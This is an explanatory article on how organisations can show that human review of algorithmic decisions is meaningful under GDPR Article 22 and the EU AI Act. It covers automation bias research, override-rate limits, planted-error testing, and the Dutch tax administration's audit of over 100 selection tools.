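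The AP cites Green and Chen's work for the claim that reviewers are more likely to see a risk when the screen includes a risk score, but their finding was more specific. They recruited 2,140 people online in the United States, lay people rather than professional reviewers, to decide whether to release defendants before trial or grant government loans for home improvements. They separated each person's estimate of the risk from the decision that followed, to see whether the score changed only the estimate or also how much the risk counted in their decision.

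The score made participants' estimates more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the pretrial cases, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk, and government aid fell by 8.3%. A loan official has to balance the chance of default against the purpose of helping people on low incomes. The score measures only the chance of default, so an official can read an accurate score correctly and still make a worse decision.

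Green and Chen acknowledge that lay people in an experiment may behave differently from experts, but note that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases. The study appeared in 2021, before today's AI systems, but the main effect it found probably depends less on the technology than on putting a number on one consideration and not on the others.

Routine can weaken a reviewer's attention even when the screen is well designed. According to the EDPS, people who monitor a system become less vigilant if it rarely makes an obvious mistake. Reviewers of a more accurate algorithm can therefore be more likely to miss the errors it still makes.

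### Protecting the reviewer's own judgement

An organisation can have reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's output, which the AP calls "cognitive forcing". This tests their discretion and can also reduce deference, because they can't anchor on a score they haven't seen. Some hospitals already encourage radiologists to work this way, and the EDPS recommends it for tasks that aren't urgent. However, a reviewer who knows the score is coming may put little effort into the first judgement, or abandon it as soon as the score appears.

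A colleague's opinion can also anchor a reviewer's judgement. According to the EDPS, when two people review a case, the first judgement is less likely to bias the second if neither knows the other's conclusion.

The AP also suggests adding random cases that the algorithm did not select. If every file has been flagged, a reviewer can treat a file's inclusion as evidence that something is wrong. Adding random files prevents this, provided the reviewer can't tell which they are. It can also help the organisation find cases the algorithm should have selected but didn't. The burden falls partly on people whom nobody had a reason to investigate, so it makes sense to keep the sample small and to contact those people only if necessary.

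To keep reviews from becoming routine, the AP proposes control questions and changes in how the software presents its output. For instance, the software could sometimes show a specific reason, such as "risk of burglary" or "risk of vandalism", instead of a general risk score. The AP warns that a different presentation may lead to a different decision. Two people with identical files could be treated differently because one reviewer saw a number and another saw a reason. Control questions carry less of this risk because every reviewer can get the same ones.

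The July 2025 guidance also calls for interfaces that prevent automation bias and present data in context, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the guidance, organisations are expected to monitor human intervention with metrics including override rates.

### What the override rate can't show

The override rate is the share of an algorithm's outcomes that reviewers reject or change. It is easy to calculate, and the AP calls it a possible starting point for further investigation, but it can't show whether the reviewers were right. Suppose an algorithm produces 1,000 outcomes, 50 of them wrong, and two teams each review them all and override ten. If the first team overrides ten wrong outcomes and the second overrides ten correct ones, both have an override rate of 1%, even though the second team missed all 50 errors.

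| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outcomes corrected | 10 | 0 |
| Correct outcomes reversed | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 60 |

Team A has removed a fifth of the errors. Team B has increased the number of errors, since the algorithm alone would have produced 50 wrong decisions. A manager who looked only at the override rate would think the teams were doing equally well.

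According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure also doesn't show how well the officers caught errors. If the system were wrong in 5% of cases, they could have corrected every error, or they could have missed every error and reversed only correct recommendations.

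An organisation can tell the two teams apart by deliberately introducing misleading data or outputs and checking whether reviewers notice, which the AP calls "mystery shopping". If it plants 20 errors that are as hard to spot as the real ones, Team A should find about four and Team B none. If it plants only five, Team A would miss all of them about a third of the time and look no better than Team B. With 20, the chance of this is about 1%.

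A reviewer who rejected everything would find every planted error, so the organisation should also check the overrides. In the example there are only ten per team, so a colleague could independently reassess them all. The EDPS checklist includes recording and analysing all overrides and a sample of other decisions (for example, 10% of the total) that covers both positive and negative outcomes.

Airports have long used this kind of test. Software inserts fake images of weapons and other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they found or missed the item. This keeps screeners alert and trains them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

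Planted errors work best for factual mistakes, such as a misplaced comma or an alert about the wrong employee, because these have a clear right answer, as does whether a bag contains a weapon. There may be no single right answer to whether an applicant would make a good team leader. The organisation must also make sure that a planted rejection never reaches a real applicant, which it can do by using fictional files. These files can also reveal selective deference. If two files contain the same error and differ only in the applicant's apparent background, reviewers should catch it equally often in both.

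When there is no clear right answer, an organisation can test for deference by having reviewers decide some cases without seeing the algorithm's output. Suppose reviewers agree with the software 80% of the time when they can't see its output, and 99% of the time when they can. If the cases are comparable, the gap shows how strongly the output influences reviewers. It doesn't show whether that influence improves their decisions, but it helps the organisation see where to investigate. The test also shows whether reviewers can still do the work unaided.

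The AP's remaining test is to count complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. These can reveal some of the errors that reviewers missed, but people who wrongly receive a loan or benefit rarely complain, and others may not know that an algorithm was involved. A rise in complaints is a good reason to investigate, but reviewers may still be missing errors when complaints are few.

The AP warns that monitoring may also make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, as happened when Polish job centre staff learned that the system recorded their corrections. Organisations should therefore explain the purpose of any tests and use the results to improve the process before using them to judge individuals.

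### Can people do what the rules ask of them?

The legal requirement may itself rest on a mistaken assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. Ben Green, who also worked on the experiment with risk scores, examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms (*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, 2021). He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable, gives a false sense of security, and lets agencies and software vendors shift the blame for harm to the staff who approve the outcomes.

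Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to review this justification and a democratic process had approved it.

The experiments partly support the first part of his argument, since they show that people often fail to correct an algorithm when the software simply displays its advice. The AP's remedies change those conditions, and none of these experiments tested them together. Green and Chen also mention evidence that experts can override some wrong predictions in practice. Effective review therefore seems possible, but an organisation has no good reason to assume that its own review works until it has tested it.

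The AP comes close to Green on this point. In its draft, the AP advises organisations to test an algorithm together with the reviewers before using it, and says they can record the results in the DPIA. But it sets no pass mark and doesn't tell organisations to abandon an algorithm if the reviewers fail.

Green's second point is harder to answer, because meaningful review takes a decision outside Article 22 even if the algorithm is poor. Other parts of the GDPR still apply, but one important restriction no longer does. Respondents to the AP's consultation raised the same concern, warning that reviewers can lend legitimacy to a system while making it harder to hold anyone responsible. In its draft, the AP also mentions researchers who warn that human intervention can act as a "band-aid" on an already broken process.

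The AP adds that its many questions about review may distract from the larger problem that a decision is inherently unethical or that using an algorithm for it is morally wrong. Suppose an insurer uses software to find the customers least likely to challenge a refusal, then refuses their claims. Its reviewers could catch every planted error about who is likely to object, and the practice would still be indefensible. The tests can't reveal this, because they measure how well people carry out a decision the organisation has already chosen to make.

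The AP's draft does not cover whether an algorithm is suitable for a particular process, so the organisation has to settle that question before it designs the review. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS is stricter in its checklist and says the organisation should not put the system into use until it has properly dealt with the risks. By that standard, a high rate of justified overrides is a reason to repair or withdraw the algorithm, even though it also shows that the reviewers are doing their job.

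## Who must prove that human review works, under the GDPR and the AI Act?

The organisation that uses the algorithm must prove that human review works. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to follow the data protection rules and be able to demonstrate that it does. The AP can therefore object without first proving that reviewers rubber-stamp decisions. It can ask the controller for evidence of meaningful review, and a controller that has none is breaching this duty.

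Much of the governance part of the AP's March 2025 draft is about having such evidence. The AP wants organisations to write down their policy on human intervention and to record in the DPIA where and how far people are involved in the process. If a lender's DPIA states that an employee reads every file before a refusal goes out, an inspector can compare this with the times when employees opened the files and the letters left the system. The inspector can't make this comparison if the DPIA says only that staff are "involved".

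Training belongs to governance too. Reviewers can't learn how an algorithm works if their employer gives them neither the time nor the documentation.

Final responsibility stays with the organisation, even if one employee approved the decision, because the GDPR's duties fall on the controller. Respondents to the AP's consultation warned that organisations may shift the blame to individual reviewers. This is tempting because the file names the reviewer but not the people who set the daily quota or bought the software. But saying that the employee should have noticed the error is a poor defence if the employee had two minutes per case.

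Respondents also pointed to outside developers, whose design choices can limit what a reviewer can do. For example, an employer may buy recruitment software that shows a score without the underlying factors, and be unable to change this. As the controller, the employer is still accountable for the review. It would do well to agree on the design before signing the contract, because afterwards it may depend on the supplier's goodwill for changes.

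### A hundred selection tools

The Dutch tax administration has been trying to produce this kind of evidence since 2025. The AP had placed it under a five-year supervision arrangement in April 2024, according to the finance ministry's memo *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). On 6 March 2025, the AP asked for details of every selection tool in use. It responded on 8 August in a letter to the State Secretary, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), expressing "serious concerns" about whether the administration could justify its selection criteria.

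According to the annexed *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the administration had more than 100 tools in use, the oldest from around 1994. The selection criteria were based on general experience for 40% of the tools and on statistical analysis for fewer than 10%. For almost 15%, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from.

The administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. For the rest, it didn't know. The AP did not treat the lack of intervention as a violation in itself, because the law doesn't require a human where the outcome has no significant effect. It also did not accept the reported intervention as proof of compliance, because the administration had only said that a person was involved and still had to find out whether that involvement was meaningful.

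A DPIA would have been the natural place to look, but the administration had carried one out for fewer than 10% of the tools. For more than 80%, it had no plans to do so or didn't know of any. It had done other privacy checks in up to 10% of cases. It later told the AP that more documentation existed, but the AP could not take this into account because some of it was unfinished and some was not yet in use.

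### What the AP asked for

The AP told the administration to submit a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing every tool, including those in development. The plan had to cover four of the five conditions from the October 2024 advice. The AP left out the fifth, that people must be able to know about the selection, partly because the other four already required so much work.

On discrimination, the AP explained what justifies a selection criterion. Each criterion must rest on validated research or on the law. The administration must record its reasons for each one and be able to show that the selection finds more violations than random checks would. Comparing a return with figures from an employer or a bank is normally justified, and a threshold amount may be if statistics support it. Sending a return to a specialised team is not a justification in itself, because it does not explain why the software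 picked the return.

The administration must then keep checking the results, preferably against a random sample, because neutral criteria can still single out one group. For example, the AP said that a combination of rules might, year after year, select chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and high deductions for care costs.

The administration had to examine human intervention in every process where a selection could have significant consequences, and improve the information, training or procedures where necessary. If a decision rested on profiling and lacked meaningful human intervention, it would need specific legislation.

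The administration also preferred the term "meaningful human contribution" for review before a decision, to distinguish it from the review a person can request afterwards. The AP kept its own term for both. It added that the administration could not justify profiling by offering human intervention after the decision. An official's later review of the return comes too late if the risk label already has significant effects.

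### The administration's plan

The State Secretary accepted the request in September 2025, and the administration delivered its plan on time. The plan, *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), lists 102 tools and ranks them by the number of returns they affect and by four warning signs. These are the use of special-category or criminal data, the use of protected characteristics such as age or nationality, a start date before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and whether the process includes human intervention.

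| Priority | Number of tools |
| --- | --- |
| Very high | 4 |
| High | 9 |
| Medium | 40 |
| Low | 26 |
| Not yet ranked | 23 |

The last warning sign records only whether a human is present, which the AP had refused to accept as sufficient. A tool whose outcomes officials approve without looking would therefore seem safer than one with no official involved, although the two are equivalent under Article 22. The plan does call for each department to make a more precise risk ranking afterwards.

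The administration estimated that testing one tool in the first phase would take 264 working days, almost half of them for the DPIA. It expected to work much faster later, as teams gained experience and combined overlapping tests, but still planned for about 21,750 working days over 2026 and 2027. Much of this time is for reconstructing reasons that nobody wrote down when the tools were built.

The plan explicitly excludes repairing past decisions. If a test shows that officials had been rubber-stamping a tool's selections, the administration will adapt the tool or the process, but the taxpayers affected would have to file an objection or use another remedy outside the plan.

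### The AP's verdict

In its letter *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (23 February 2026), the AP called the plan "a solid basis" but said its success would depend on execution. It announced follow-up checks on the tests and warned that delay could lead to heavier enforcement.

The AP's main objection on human review is in the annex, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*. The administration's definition of meaningful human intervention relied heavily on whether the official could judge if a selection was justified in a particular case. The AP replied that how an organisation arranges the intervention is essential, and referred to all four groups of criteria in its July 2025 guidance.

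The administration's definition is close to the test in the AP's 2024 advice, which was mainly whether an official had checked the assumption behind the selection. The newer standard is more demanding, because an official may see that the software wrongly selected a return and still lack the time or authority to act on it.

In March 2026, the State Secretary told parliament that tools found not to comply with the GDPR would have to be adapted or taken out of use. According to that update, *Actuele onderwerpen, moties en toezeggingen* (2026), the administration aimed to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and to complete the whole plan a year later.

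One of the tests depended on advice from the AP. To check whether a tool discriminates by ethnicity, for example, an organisation may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids it to use. The AP had expected to give its advice in the last quarter of 2025, and the plan counted on an answer in early 2026. Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, reported on 2 September that, according to the AP, the administration may use such data for these checks in exceptional cases.

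### Ten failures out of twelve

The AP reported on data protection at the tax administration from 2024 to mid-2026. The government sent the report to parliament on 11 November 2026 with a cover letter, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). The administration failed to meet the requirements in ten of the twelve areas the AP examined, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), a story from the news agency ANP. Several of the failures did not involve algorithms, such as too many employees having access to personal data in some systems. But the AP also found that the administration could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention and was doing too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection.

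The administration had so far examined only 3 of 100 algorithms, according to a headline from the newspaper *Trouw* in Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026). If this counts completed tests under the plan, at least ten of the 13 tools that originally had high or very high priority still had no completed test, with the deadline seven weeks away. The administration said it was looking for improvements it could make sooner, but that getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

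The AP found that the administration has failed in its duty to demonstrate that officials review returns carefully. It did not find that officials approve whatever the software selects, and some may review returns carefully. Taxpayers can't tell whether an official really assessed their return, and the administration can't tell either until it has done the tests.

### What the AI Act adds

Under the GDPR, the organisation that makes the decision must prove that human review works, even if another company designed the software. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's human oversight requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

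Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The system must help them remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take.

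Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the provider's instructions, and to monitor the system in use. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies, including lenders that use credit scoring, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight.

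The AP's March 2025 draft takes several ideas from Article 14 of the AI Act: reviewers should understand the system, interpret its output, resist automation bias and be free to overrule it. The Act goes further by making the provider partly responsible for enabling this. This addresses the respondents' complaint about outside developers, because an employer that buys high-risk recruitment software will be able to expect a product that allows for real oversight, although it must still organise that oversight itself.

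| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, human oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whatever the technology | An AI system that the Act classes as high-risk |
| Who is bound | The controller | The provider and the deployer |
| What the human is for | To determine the outcome for an individual before it takes effect | To prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights while the system is in use |
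| What follows from failure | The decision counts as solely automated and is unlawful unless an exception applies. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. | The provider or deployer breaches its own duty, whether or not any decision was wrong. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. |

Complying with one law does not prove compliance with the other. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to review each outcome. A lender could let software refuse applicants automatically while trained staff watch for malfunctions and can stop the system at any moment. That may be good oversight under the AI Act, but every refusal is still a solely automated decision under the GDPR, so the lender needs an exception.

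Conversely, a recruiter may read every application and ignore the software's score whenever it seems wrong, so the rejections fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The developer still violates the AI Act if the software is high-risk and the developer did not design it for human oversight.

Many systems fall under only one of the two laws. According to the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, the definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The AP found that machine learning helped set the criteria or their weights in only a small number of the tax administration's tools. Under the recitals, systems that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings also should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. Most of the 102 tools therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, and the administration's duty to show that its officials'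 review is meaningful comes from the GDPR.

### Start dates and supervision

The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Employers and lenders can't wait until then to introduce meaningful review, because Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

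The AP will probably enforce much of the AI Act in the Netherlands. In November 2024, the AP and the RDI, the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure, advised the government to have the AP supervise most of the listed high-risk uses, with exceptions for areas such as finance, where other regulators have the expertise. This division needs a Dutch implementing act. The AP's supervision plan for 2026 included monitoring the tax administration's preparations for the AI Act, as the State Secretary wrote to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in February.

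### Who gets an explanation?

People who receive a decision can do little with the controller's internal evidence if they don't know how the algorithm affected them. The GDPR gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court ruled that this right includes an explanation of the procedure and principles the controller actually applied to their data. The AP's draft guidelines of April 2026 describe what such an explanation should contain.

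Those guidelines leave a gap when a human reviews the decision. If a bank employee genuinely assesses a refusal, it is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses this particular right to an explanation even though a credit score may have strongly influenced the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap for decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, including those a human takes. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

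A lender would therefore be wise to prepare explanations for reviewed refusals as well as automated ones. To explain the score's role in a reviewed refusal, it has to know how much its reviewers rely on the score, and it has to show the AP the same thing.
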